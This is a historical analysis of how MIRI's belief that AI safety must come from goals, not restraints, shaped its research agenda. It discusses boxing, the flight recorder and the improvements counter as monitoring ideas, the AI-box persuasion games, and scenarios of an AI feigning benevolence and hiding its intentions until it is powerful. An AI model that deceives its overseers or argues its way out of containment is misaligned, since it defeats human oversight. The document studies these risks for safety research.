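# How the belief that AI safety must come from goals, not restraints, shaped early research priorities

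## The institute, its central belief and the question of influence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger that machines smarter than people would pose to humanity. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name in 2013. MIRI describes itself as the first organisation to treat the goals of such machines as a technical problem, which researchers now call alignment.

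From 2001 the institute's writers held that an advanced AI is safe only if it has the right goals, a view that may be called the goals-not-restraints doctrine. They saw boxes, guards and monitors as a fallback at most, because a machine much cleverer than the people controlling it would probably find a way round them.

An example shows the difference between the two kinds of safety measure. One AI has a live internet connection and no wish to use it. Another badly wants to go online, but its operators have unplugged the cable. On an ordinary day, nobody could tell them apart by their traffic. If a technician plugs the cable back in by mistake, the second AI goes online, while the first carries on as before. However, the first AI's good behaviour depends entirely on its designers having got its wishes right, because its connection is already live.

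The same contrast has a compact form in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and its preferences. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In the textbook account the agent goes through the actions open to it and works out an expected utility for each:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes that action, and U(o) is the outcome's utility. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Work on goals is concerned with U, while a restraint leaves U unchanged and either removes some of the agent's available actions or makes a forbidden action less likely to succeed.

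People who hold the doctrine object to restraints because designers can only rule out actions they have thought of. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrated this with an experiment that Bird and Layzell published in 2002. A genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, was set to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. It ended up using the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. The case supports the claim that a search can find routes its designers overlooked. It gives less clear support for preferring goals to restraints, because the algorithm did exactly what its scoring rule rewarded, and a badly stated goal has the same kind of gap as a badly designed restraint.

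The institute's preferred remedy was Friendly AI, co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose own motivations make it benefit people and not harm them, however capable it becomes. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky made it a planning assumption that AIs "cannot be forcibly constrained". In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues rejected the idea of a "conscience module" that would hold an AI back against its preferences, and proposed to find, among all possible minds, one that "prefers to be Friendly". They gave the example of Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and would therefore refuse a pill that made him want to. In the same way, an AI with good goals should preserve them when it upgrades itself, provided that it can correctly predict how each upgrade will affect it. The argument depends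 heavily on that condition, and much of the institute's later mathematics concerns it.

### A short history

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the institute on 27 July 2000, according to the online chronology *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI says its original purpose was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In its tax filings for 2000 to 2006, the institute said it aimed to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so the founders had some notion of friendliness from the start, but they meant to build the machine. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that fitting such a machine to humane values would be a problem. The building project did not stop at once. In July 2001, a month after *Creating Friendly AI* came out, the institute started work on Flare, a programming language for AI development,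 which it abandoned only in 2003.

From about 2006 to 2012 the institute put much of its effort into building a community. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, and the discussion site LessWrong grew out of them. The institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference whose subjects ranged from AI to regenerative medicine. It then passed the Summit to Singularity University and the training in rationality to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. When it announced its new name, MIRI (2013) promised "a singular focus on research".

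The institute worked on foundational mathematics until about 2018. In 2017 its leaders added a second, more engineering-heavy line of alignment research because they had come to fear that powerful AI might arrive fairly soon. By 2020 they doubted that any of the institute's research would produce useful results in time, and in 2023 and 2024 the institute turned to public communication and AI governance.

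The doctrine was in print by 2001, and the concentrated programme of mathematics came twelve years later. In between, people who held the same belief designed a programming language and organised conferences. Because the belief stayed the same while the activities changed, it cannot by itself explain the changes. It could still explain which problems the institute's researchers chose when they did do research.

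### The topics on either side of the line

Value specification is the problem of stating the goals that people would want a machine to pursue, or having the machine learn them. Yudkowsky described one way this can go wrong in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). An AI that learns to make humans smile may end up with a utility function that it can satisfy by filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The AI achieves its goal without any breach of security, and the fault is in the goal itself.

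The institute took up decision theory because an agent that can rewrite its own code can also rewrite how it makes decisions. If safety depends on the agent's goals, the agent needs a decision method that it would see no reason to replace, or would replace only with one that is as safe.

Agent foundations is the institute's mathematical research on idealised reasoning, choice and self-modification. It published the agenda in December 2014 and gave it the "agent foundations" title in 2016, to distinguish it from a newer agenda. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) listed six supporting papers. Besides decision theory and value learning, they dealt with these topics:

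- logical uncertainty, or how confident to be in a mathematical claim that one has not had time to prove;
- Vingean reflection, or how an agent can reason reliably about a successor more intelligent than itself;
- realistic world-models, for agents that are part of the world they are modelling;
- corrigibility, the property of an AI that accepts correction or shutdown by its operators and does not work against it.

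Restraints include containment, also called boxing or confinement, which limits what an AI can reach or affect, for instance by isolating its computer. A related proposal is Oracle AI, which would only answer questions and take no other action in the world. Monitoring means recording and inspecting what an AI does or how it reasons, so that people can notice trouble and step in. None of the six papers is mainly about containment or monitoring.

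Corrigibility makes the line between goals and restraints harder to draw than the example of the two AIs suggests. An off switch is a restraint, but it works on a clever machine only if the machine doesn't interfere with it, and the institute's researchers wanted to achieve this by shaping the machine's preferences. Taylor (2016) distinguished value specification from "error tolerance", the design of systems that avoid large side effects and bad incentives even when their objective is somewhat wrong. Like a restraint, error tolerance allows for the designers' mistakes, but it belongs on the goals side of the doctrine because it operates inside the agent.

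### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that the doctrine caused the institute's choice of research. It implies that if the institute's leaders had thought restraints could hold a very capable AI, they would have put a good share of their effort into containment, monitoring and testing, and less into value specification, decision theory and agent foundations.

Two kinds of evidence would support the claim that this belief shaped research priorities. The first is a text in which the priorities follow from the belief. The 2010 paper comes close. In it, Yudkowsky and colleagues say that the task is to select an AI with the right preferences, then recommend research on architectures that keep stable goals while modifying themselves, and on decision theories that are stable under self-modification. Someone who started from restraints would hardly have arrived at that list. The second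 is a comparison with people who worked in the same years with similar means, did not hold the belief, and chose different priorities.

The institute was not alone in holding this belief, so the comparison needs some care. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher outside the institute, also called it "crucial" to give a superintelligence human-friendly motivations. A contemporary who shared the belief but still worked on containment would count against the hypothesis, at least in its strong form.

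At least five other explanations could produce the same choice of topics.

An organisation studies what its available people are good at. MIRI (2013) reported that the institute's first research workshop, in November 2012, had four participants: Yudkowsky, one researcher from UC Berkeley and two people from Google. Its subject was logic, probability and reflection. In a group that small, the tastes of two or three people can settle the agenda. But the available talent was not fully independent of the doctrine. Many participants in the institute's visiting fellows programme had first come across it through LessWrong, a site that grew out of Yudkowsky's own writing on decision theory and AI. If the belief attracted the mathematicians, it may have influenced the research through them.

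The institute may have favoured pencil-and-paper work because it was cheap. Its fundraising drives of 2005–2006 and 2010–2011 offered to match gifts up to $100,000 and $125,000, and in 2009 it discovered that a former contractor had embezzled $118,803. An organisation of that size could not have run a large experimental programme, whatever it believed. Its funding later grew, and by July 2022 it had received more than $14.7 million from the funder Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. If lack of money had kept the institute from working on monitoring and testing, it should have moved somewhat towards them as its funding grew. Lack of money is also a weak explanation for the absence of theoretical work on containment, which costs no more than other theoretical work.

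A rival explanation, which Soares and Fallenstein gave themselves, is that researchers had no capable systems to test on. They wrote that without working designs for smarter-than-human systems, it is difficult if not impossible to begin most of the work of aligning real ones, so they looked for problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would face. A commenter on the LessWrong post *MIRI's technical research agenda* replied that safety and capability must develop together, and that even a primitive prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety. The lack of capable systems explains the neglect of testing better than the neglect of containment, because researchers can study how to isolate a program without having a superintelligent one.

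**Belief in a sudden jump in AI ability.** Monitoring works only if people have time to notice a problem and act. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that the first AI able to do AI research at a human level might reach superintelligence faster than researchers and policy-makers could develop adequate safety measures. Anyone who expects this has a reason to neglect monitoring, whether or not a clever AI could be contained. The institute's writers used the expected jump as part of their case for the doctrine, so the two beliefs mostly appear together. Readers could tell them apart by the reason a text gives for dismissing a restraint. The objection that people would have no time to act reflects belief in the jump, while the objection that the AI would be too clever to contain, however slowly it became so, reflects the doctrine.

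A small institute may sensibly leave alone what others are already doing. Soares and Fallenstein said they wanted problems that were tractable, uncrowded, specific to aligned systems and unsafe to hand over to an AI. They called program verification, the mathematical proof that software meets its specification, "absolutely crucial", but left it out because a lively community was already working on it. They clearly did not omit it out of a low opinion of the topic. Whether the same explanation applies to containment depends on whether anyone was studying the containment of advanced AI at the time, or whether the institute only had reason to expect that someone would.

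### What the evidence can settle

The founding texts can show that the belief came before the research and how firmly their writers held it. A cause must come before its effect, but that order alone is far from proof that the belief shaped the research. Plans and problem lists are better evidence because the institute's staff gave reasons for their choices in them. A reader can check whether those reasons depend on the belief or on something else, such as the uncrowdedness test. Stated reasons are still imperfect evidence, because people also write them for donors and recruits, sometimes after the choice is made.

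The theoretical results show what the chosen problems required, and whether questions about off switches and confinement came back in mathematical form after the institute had set them aside. The work may also have continued partly through momentum, because a researcher with a promising theorem has reason to keep developing it whatever he thinks about restraints.

The institute's contemporaries are the closest thing to a control group. They also had no capable systems to test on, so that lack cannot explain any difference between their research and the institute's. Training or funding might explain it instead, and checking this requires budgets as well as testimony from insiders and outside reviewers. Memory is fallible and reviewers had their own views, but a budget at least limits what an organisation could have done.

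The record of laboratories and public institutes since 2016 is the hardest to interpret, because capable systems, large budgets and staff with other beliefs all arrived within a few years of each other. It can be used to identify who took up monitoring, testing and containment. It can also weaken the hypothesis. If researchers who still believed that safety must come from goals began to build monitors once capable systems existed, then the earlier lack of such systems explains more of the neglect, and the belief explains less.

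## What the founding texts said about restraints

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky gave monitoring more thought than the belief that safety must come from goals would suggest. He described a way of recording everything an AI had ever thought, a less demanding substitute, and an automatic brake for programs that improve themselves. He considered restraints but ranked them below work on goals. He gave his reasons, so readers can check how much they came from that belief and how much from something else, such as lack of money.

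### What "conservative" meant

Yudkowsky called it "conservative" to assume that nobody can forcibly constrain an AI, using the word as an engineer would. A conservative forecast of a toll bridge's income assumes half the expected number of drivers, but a conservative design for the bridge assumes ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, an AI that stays friendly while it commands very powerful technology could probably also run a city's traffic lights safely, but the reverse may not hold. Yudkowsky therefore told designers to plan for the hard case, in which the AI reaches superintelligence within weeks or hours, nobody can count on shutting down a faulty first version, and the AI could probably hide hostile thoughts if it tried.

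Read this way, the assumption is a design rule that no plan should depend on restraints, even though they may sometimes work. However, Yudkowsky also wrote that he thought a very rapid rise was most likely, so for him the assumption was partly a forecast too.

The same list of conservative assumptions includes one that is a reason to want restraints, which is that the programmers make fundamental philosophical errors. An engineer who takes the whole list seriously has to plan for bad goals as well as broken restraints, and engineers usually guard against a bad component by putting something outside it that limits the damage. Yudkowsky instead added another layer of goal design. He wanted an AI that treats its own goals as possibly mistaken and takes what its programmers tell it as evidence about what the goals should be, so that it could recover from errors in its original instructions. He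 thought designing this structure was the part of the work unique to Friendly AI, and most of the book-length text is about it.

### The attack on the adversarial attitude

Yudkowsky wanted to replace what he called the "adversarial attitude," in which people worry about an AI as they would about a human who might rebel or betray them, and add layers of safeguards. He wrote that "you've already lost" if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, and objected that these safeguards deal with events that come long after the AI has started to go wrong.

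He anticipated the objection that giving up this attitude leaves people defenceless, and answered that a Friendly AI would want safeguards too. Stray radiation might flip a bit in its memory, or a programming error might turn it into something its present self would regard as dangerous. If asked about another AI that was new and untested, it would recommend precautions. If it has no bias in its own favour, it should recommend the same precautions for itself.

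Yudkowsky did not write this as a formula, but it amounts to a simple comparison. Let p be the probability that the AI goes wrong, B the harm that the safeguard would then prevent, and C the cost of the safeguard to an AI that is still friendly. The safeguard is worth having if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

If p is 1 in 100, it is worthwhile whenever the harm is more than 99 times as large as the drawback, and the loss of everyone's future easily meets that condition.

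Yudkowsky also had a technical reason for wanting the AI's consent. An AI that can rewrite its own code can delete any line its programmers wrote, so a safeguard lasts only if the AI sees the point of it. If it does, it will rebuild the safeguard even after an accident erases it.

However, the scheme gives no protection against an AI that was never friendly and is clever enough to pretend. Consent protects against an AI that is friendly now and goes wrong later, because the present AI helps to bind the future one. Yudkowsky would have to reply that the programmers obtain consent while the AI is too immature to plan a deception. They would then need monitoring and testing to find out when that period ends.

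### The flight recorder

Yudkowsky designed his main monitoring device to catch an AI that is good at deceiving its programmers. If an AI with humanlike general intelligence loses its good goals, it will probably realise that its programmers would now want to correct it, and that its best course is to feign friendliness until it reaches superintelligence. Once it has disguised its thoughts, inspecting them will reveal nothing wrong. The programmers can catch it only if they are monitoring it when it forms the plan, before the disguise is in place.

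The "flight recorder" removes that time limit. It works like this:

1. The AI runs on fully deterministic hardware, so the same starting state and the same inputs always give the same result.
2. A recorder logs every input from outside, including keystrokes and changes to the source code, with timing accurate to the clock tick. It taps the data before they reach any point that the AI controls, and it writes to storage that neither the AI nor the local staff can alter.
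3. To examine a past moment, the programmers restore an earlier state, reset the clocks and feed in the logged inputs again. The machine passes through exactly the states it went through the first time.
4. They stop it wherever they like and search its mind for the thought that it should now hide its intentions.

In symbols, if s is the AI's complete internal state at clock tick t and x is the input at that tick, then

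s(t + 1) = f(s(t), x(t))

where f is the fixed behaviour of the machine. The starting state and the logged inputs together determine every later state, so nobody has to store the thoughts themselves.

The programmers can also replay the AI's whole history to confirm that the log includes everything that reached it. Yudkowsky thought the open-ended search for deception was more important. Without a recorder, an AI has to fool only the inspection tools that exist at the time, and it can improve its disguise as the tools improve. A recording lets people re-examine any moment with better tools, so the AI must also fool every tool built later.

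He acknowledged that the recorder would have to run from the first version of the AI that can read its own source code, and from the start of any earlier AI that might have contaminated it. The programmers would also have to build the inspection tools without any help from the AI, which he expected them to find very onerous. A full replay would take as much computing power as the AI had used since it began, so checking a three-year-old project might take three years. He suggested weekly snapshots as a partial substitute. They may miss the moment of decision, but an AI with something to hide would still have to hide it in every snapshot from all inspection tools developed later.

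Yudkowsky gave two reasons for ranking the recorder low. First, only very large and well-funded projects could afford it, and the institute was unlikely to have that kind of money from the start. Second, the recorder would mainly relieve anxiety, and the relief was "out of all proportion to the amount of risk reduction". He added that developers with the adversarial attitude would feel the most relief, and that a recorder was a necessity only from their standpoint.

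Unlike the cost argument, the argument from anxiety depends on the doctrine. Yudkowsky did not estimate how likely a hidden change of goals was, or how often a recorder would expose one. He could call the reduction in risk small because he expected success or failure to depend on how well the designers had built the goals. By his own account, two developers who were offered the same recorder at the same price would value it differently depending on their attitude to the AI. This passage is the most direct example in the founding texts of the belief setting a priority, although Yudkowsky also wrote there that the recorder reduced risk enough to justify the effort for anyone with very high funding.

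In this passage, he did not base his objections to the recorder on his belief in a sudden jump to superintelligence. That belief would have been reason enough to neglect the recorder, because a recorder finds deception only after the event, and an AI that becomes superintelligent within hours leaves nobody time to look.

The "poor man's flight recorder" was Yudkowsky's alternative for projects without much money. The programmers teach the AI that hiding its thoughts is wrong, and it helps them build a subsystem that summarises its thoughts in readable language and writes the summaries to a record it cannot alter. Developers now read the written reasoning of language models for a similar purpose. Yudkowsky listed three conditions for the device to work. The wish to hide something must show up at the level of detail that the summaries capture, a person using trustworthy tools must be able to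 recognise it, and it must get into the record before the AI can act on it. Each condition raises a research question, such as what level of summary is enough or how an intention to deceive looks when written down. Yudkowsky left these questions open and concluded that the device was "better than nothing".

### A restraint that Yudkowsky recommended to everyone

Yudkowsky supported at least one restraint, despite the doctrine that safety must come from goals. He proposed an "improvements counter" for any program that improves itself, however primitive and whether or not anybody meant it to become intelligent. The program counts the changes it makes to itself, such as a new problem-solving rule or a better setting. If it normally makes 1,000 a day and suddenly reaches 50,000 without a programmer's approval, it stops trying to improve and alerts the staff. At 51,000 it saves its state and shuts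 down. It checks the count after every change, because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour.

This is a monitor with an off switch, and it works without the program's agreement. Yudkowsky was serious about this precaution. Eurisko, an earlier self-improving program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, had only a tiny chance of causing disaster, but he complained that nobody had seen any risk in it at all. He pointed out that during the Manhattan Project, people had at least taken seriously a tiny chance that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

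He recommended the counter because it was a "relatively mundane programming problem" and did not require anyone to solve a frontier research problem first. He also called it makeshift. A more mature AI would notice that something had switched off its self-improvement and might see this as a fault to repair, so from that stage on the safeguard would work only if the AI agreed to it. His recommendation shows that he was willing to use restraints on an immature AI, and that he treated them as a routine precaution for a programmer to install while the researchers worked on goals.

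### The AI-box games

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky wrote that an unfriendly AI far above human level would probably mean a total loss for humanity, even if its makers locked it in a basement with only a text terminal. The following year he began using a game to argue the point.

Under the rules that Yudkowsky published in 2002, one person plays an AI in a sealed computer and another plays the gatekeeper, who alone can let it out. They type messages to each other for at least two hours. The AI's player may not offer real money or favours and wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily releases the AI. Both players agree to reveal nothing except the result. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean in July, with $20 at stake. He won both times. He later played three more games for much larger sums, won one, lost two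 and then stopped.

A gatekeeper who says that no possible words could change his mind, and then opens the box, has disproved his own claim, and readers don't need a transcript to see that. The first two opponents had made claims of this kind. The three later opponents seemed to Yudkowsky to be curious rather than convinced that they couldn't be persuaded, so their games tested something slightly different. The results are nearly worthless as an estimate of how often a gatekeeper would give in. Even if all five games were independent trials of the same contest, three wins would be consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, at the 95% confidence level. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

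It is hard to judge how far the games carry over to a real AI. The person playing the AI had only human ability and a few hours, while a superintelligence would be more capable and might have years, so a human win looks like a warning. But the gatekeeper who gave in to Yudkowsky in the first game missed out on only $10, and a real one might be harder to persuade because he would think many lives depended on his answer. The transcripts would help settle which difference matters more, because they would show whether the winning argument relied on the situation being a game.

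Yudkowsky kept the transcripts of his AI-box experiments secret so that sceptics could not read them and decide that they would have held out. This secrecy makes sense for someone who wants to shake people's confidence in boxes, but it hinders anyone who wants to build a better box, because they most need a record of how the last one failed. He also listed variants, including one in which a whole committee must agree to the release and another in which the gatekeeper can open the box but has no authority to do so. Somebody could have tested these changes to the restraint with almost no effort, but he wrote that he did not have that much time and that people who wanted to try them were on their own.

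The games served to persuade other people of his belief. They cannot have been its source, because they began nine months after *Creating Friendly AI* came out.

### A critic who wanted outside inspectors

Bill Hibbard, who had written a book with his own proposals for safe AI, objected early to the institute's neglect of outside checks. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that corporations and governments would own the most powerful AIs and give them values that served profit or power. He wanted public regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development. He also complained that the guidelines left programmers to define key words such as "valid" and "good".

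In a reply to two mailing lists the next day, Yudkowsky (2003) called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete", but he rejected the proposal because he thought it rested on a mistaken picture of AI. He expected one AI to improve itself very rapidly and leave the others behind, and he thought a government inspector could not tell from a design whether it was safe. He knew of no guidelines that would protect a project whose researchers did not understand the subject deeply enough to have written them. He would not worry in the same way about AIs that were incapable of a rapid rise, even if they had large effects on society.

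Yudkowsky dismissed outside inspection because of the expected jump and because inspectors would lack the knowledge to judge what they saw, not because a clever AI would defeat its guards. The doctrine therefore explains less of his attitude to oversight of developers than of his attitude to the flight recorder. In the same message, he accepted a restraint on immature systems, writing that a young Friendly AI should not be "meddling in the real world at all".

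Hibbard also wanted the regulators to make sure that developers gave their AIs values that protect everyone's interests. He thus agreed that safety depends heavily on an AI's values, which is compatible with his conclusion that someone outside should check them.

### From the 2008 chapter to the non-adversarial principle

Yudkowsky returned to the dangers of AI in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). He opened a draft dated 31 August 2006 by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it (Yudkowsky, 2006). He then discussed the human tendency to imagine that other minds are like our own, which he had earlier blamed for the adversarial attitude.

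In their 2010 paper on catastrophic risks, Yudkowsky and colleagues cited the chapter for their account of Friendly AI, whose good motivations had to be "reliably stable under self-improvement". They called promoting such AI the institute's primary approach. They used an example from chess to explain why the stress on stability had grown since 2001. Inspecting Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, cannot prove that it will beat Garry Kasparov, but might show that it is searching for winning positions. Researchers might likewise prove what an AI is trying to do even if they could not prove that it will succeed.

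They wanted proof because an AI that rewrites itself may make a million changes in a row, and any one of them could be catastrophic. A calculation shows how demanding that is. If each change has an independent probability q of a disastrous error, the chance of getting through n changes safely is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If a million changes each have a one-in-a-million chance of error, the chance that all of them are error-free is about 37%. To raise that to 99%, the error rate must fall to about one in 100 million. No realistic amount of testing could establish a rate that low, but a mathematical proof might.

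Yudkowsky and colleagues based their hope of such guarantees on computer chips being almost perfectly deterministic. In 2001, the flight recorder had relied on the same property to let people discover afterward what an AI had thought. By 2010, determinism had become a reason to expect a proof of what an AI would want.

The paper warns that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful, a concern that bears directly on monitoring, but it proposes no research on how to detect the imitation. Its list of programmes to encourage extends well beyond Friendly AI to emulations of human brains, mathematical models of the risks, better forecasting and international cooperation. The list includes computer security only as a source of tools for modelling risks, and it omits containment entirely. The institute's small size cannot explain this omission, because the authors said they were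 too small to do all the research themselves and hoped that others would join in. They wanted work whose benefits would build up over time, and they expected that learning how to reduce risks would become easier as advanced AI came closer, so they may have thought that containment could wait.

The most careful statement of where restraints belong is a later, undated entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. It sets out the *Non-Adversarial Principle*, which says that designers should ensure that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its human operators never come into conflict. When designers give an AI an off switch, they should first consider how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to defend the switch. The institute's researchers have studied this problem under the name "corrigibility".

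The principle rests partly on the point that designers cannot rule out escape routes they have not imagined. Running a program that searches for such routes is also wasteful, even if it never finds one. According to the entry, designers should therefore work as though the airgap, the physical separation of the AI's computers from any network, did not exist, and then install it anyway. The airgap is a backup, like the concrete containment shell of a nuclear power station, whose operators do not plan to let the core melt. If the AI ever tries to escape, the staff should be astonished and look for the assumption that failed.

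This view of restraints is more generous than the one in the passage on the flight recorder. It also implies a further use for them, which the text does not develop. An attempted escape is evidence that the goals are wrong, but someone has to notice it. That requires monitoring the airgap with instruments that can tell an attempt from ordinary activity. The comparison with nuclear power also supports research on restraints, because engineers calculate and test what a containment shell can withstand even though they hope never to need it.

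### Testing the inference from doctrine to research

Taken together, these texts supply an argument that leads from the doctrine to the institute's later mathematics:

1. No restraint will hold for good against a mind much cleverer than its keepers.
2. The safety of such a mind therefore depends on its having the right goals.
3. Because it will rewrite itself, the goals must survive every rewrite.
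4. To show that they will survive, researchers need a theory of how an agent should choose and how it can reason about itself.

The claim that no restraint will last is plausible for a superintelligence, mainly because it might find escape routes that nobody has imagined. The box games add little support. But the claim is about permanent restraints, and Yudkowsky relied on temporary ones for immature systems. A temporary restraint may be enough if people use the time to find out whether the system's goals are right. Whether they would have enough time depends on how suddenly AI improves, so the case against relying on restraints rests partly on the belief in a sudden jump.

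The conclusion that safety must then come from the right goals rests on a political judgement as well as a technical one, because it assumes that somebody will build the machine. Yudkowsky considered the option of not building it, under the name "relinquishment", and rejected it. He argued that computing power would keep getting cheaper, so a state or faction that ignored a ban would be the first to build the machine.

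Stable goals matter a great deal for an AI that rewrites its own code a million times without supervision, and less for one whose human developers make the changes and can examine each new version before using it. In 2001 the institute planned to build the self-modifying kind, so its staff had good reason to worry about stability.

The belief that safety must come from stable goals does not by itself explain the turn to a mathematical theory of choice and self-reference. Yudkowsky already held that belief in 2001, and already worried about self-modification, but he responded with a detailed mental architecture for an AI that learns its goals from its programmers. In 2010 he and his colleagues pointed to decision theories that stay stable under self-modification, and to Gödel machines, theoretical programs that rewrite themselves only after proving that the change is an improvement. Something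 else must have led them to mathematics, perhaps the failure of the earlier design to reach the precision that Yudkowsky had told Hibbard it needed, or the interests of the people who had joined by then.

None of this explains why restraints received so little research. To explain that, the argument has to move from the claim that restraints are not enough to the claim that they need no study. This step is its weakest point, and no founding text states or defends it. Yudkowsky came closest when he praised the improvements counter for needing no new research, but his other proposals were full of unsolved problems. The flight recorder needed inspection tools that did not exist, and the less demanding version needed a way to recognise an intention to deceive. Anyone who believes that safety depends entirely on an AI's goals has a special reason to want such tools, because without them it is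 very hard to discover that the goals are wrong in time to correct them.

A shortage of staff could reasonably justify the institute's own priorities in 2001. Yudkowsky was its only available expert on Friendliness, and it made sense for one person to work on the part without which everything else would fail. But that reason does not cover the 2010 list, in which Yudkowsky and colleagues told other researchers what to work on.

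## What the plans and problem lists put first

From about 2007 to 2016, the institute published several plans and lists of research problems. Counting their entries shows how much space each subject had at a given date. But the entries record what people meant to study, so the counts don't show whether an entry led to years of work or none.

### A wide programme that included tests

The broadest list is the Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011), an unsigned web page that a blog reposted on 7 April 2011. The text is clearly older than the repost, and somebody at the institute probably wrote it in 2007 or 2008. The latest dated work it mentions is from 2006, and several of its projects draw on the ideas of Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who became the institute's director of research in 2007, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. *Research Areas* sets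 out a first phase of research, to be followed by a second in which the institute would concentrate on designing and engineering an AGI.

The page lists 23 projects in eight areas, which range from the mathematical theory of intelligence to ethics, software tools and the comparison of existing AGI designs. Two became central to the institute's later mathematics. One was to develop a decision theory for agents that rewrite their own source code, and the other was to find the conditions under which such an agent's goals stay the same. The list also included a plan to adapt Lojban, a constructed language based on logic, so that people could give early AIs unambiguous instructions.

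Testing was a separate research area. The institute wanted to put AIs into AGISim, a simulated three-dimensional world, and assess how ethically they behaved when dealing with other agents. It conceded that such tests could not guarantee safety, but expected them to be far more rigorous than anything then available. It wanted the work to begin soon, so that "ethics testing" would become a standard part of AGI development.

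No research area was dedicated to containment. The closest project was a provably correct operating system, an application of program verification. Such a system would make a good foundation for a sealed box, but the institute did not mention that use.

The institute also planned experiments. A later forum post, *SIAI's Short-Term Research Program*, reproduces a 2007 announcement in which the institute proposed that MOSES, a program-learning system, be applied to itself to improve how it learns. The institute sought money to hire two research fellows to work on such experiments and on the mathematics of self-improving AI.

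It is doubtful how much of this programme anyone carried out. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), Goertzel, the institute's former research director, recalled that the only institute research he had directed was OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that it helped to fund, and that others directed the rest. The page is therefore better evidence of what the institute was willing to endorse than of how its staff spent their time.

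The experimental side disappeared after Goertzel's role ended. A former visiting fellow, commenting on the forum post, had heard that the people then in charge considered practical experiments too unsafe. Goertzel gave a similar explanation. Anyone who thinks that an early system might suddenly improve itself and destroy humanity has a strong reason not to build or test one. But this belief in a sudden jump gives no reason to neglect containment. Someone who fears that an experiment may get out of control should, if anything, want better containment.

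The institute's tax filings changed in the same direction. In 2007 it described its purpose as developing a safe, self-modifying AGI, according to the *Timeline*. From 2010 it said it aimed to develop the "theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI.

### Friendly AI theory in 2011

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (August 2011) told supporters what the institute would do next. The first of its three core strategies was to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory and related fields, but only four of the 20 numbered tasks under the three strategies concern research. Nine concern outreach, recruiting supporters and fundraising, and seven concern running the organisation.

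The plan's four research tasks were to clarify the open problems, recruit people who could solve them, have those people solve them, and estimate the current level of risk from AI. The plan does not mention containment, monitoring or testing, but this is limited evidence of its priorities. It does not break Friendly AI theory down into specific problems, so it does not name value specification either.

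The institute planned to look for researchers at the Math Olympiad and at Top Coder, a programming contest, and to invite four to eight more research associates in AI, decision theory and neighbouring fields. If fundraising grew by $500,000, it would hire two more full-time researchers and run a summer programme to teach decision theory and other relevant research to young people with outstanding results in mathematics or computing. It would also pay for prizes, visiting professors and workshops. The institute listed neither testing nor containment among the uses for the extra money, so a shortage of funds does not convincingly explain their absence in 2011.

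In the same plan, the institute called itself the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. If its leaders believed that, they could not easily have assumed that a similar organisation was working on containment, though they may have expected computer scientists to do so as part of their normal work.

A fuller list followed within months. Around the end of 2011, Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director that November, compiled a public list of open problems for people who wanted to give money or do research. Of its 29 main questions, ten are about safe AI architectures, seven are about safe goals, and twelve are about strategy, such as how to avoid an arms race. One of the architecture questions asks whether anyone can build a safely confined AI or an Oracle AI. Muehlhauser presented good goals and outside constraint as two approaches to controlling a powerful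 AI, and did not say which researchers should prefer.

This is weak evidence against the strict form of the hypothesis. The man who led the institute into mathematics had listed containment as an open research question about fifteen months earlier. It was only one of 29 entries, but he would have left it out if he had been convinced the subject was worthless.

### The choice of mathematics

In April 2013, MIRI published its strategy for the year to explain a change of course to supporters (MIRI, 2013). The institute would do less public outreach and give priority to the mathematics of Friendly AI. Its leaders had spent dozens of hours on the decision and consulted more than 20 outside advisers.

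They divided the institute's past research into three kinds. Expository work explains what specialists already know, strategic work is about how technology will develop and what would help, and the third kind is work on Friendly AI itself. They then split the Friendly AI problems into philosophy and mathematics. A philosophy problem is one that nobody can yet state precisely, and their example was how to extrapolate human values. A mathematics problem is precise enough for a mathematician to start work on it. They gave mostly practical reasons for preferring mathematics, such as the institute's expertise and how easily academics could be interested in it.

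The options that MIRI's leaders turned down did not include containment. MIRI described Friendly AI as "one promising approach" to the risks and did not go on to describe another. If the doctrine shaped this decision, it probably did so earlier, by determining which subjects the leaders would compare.

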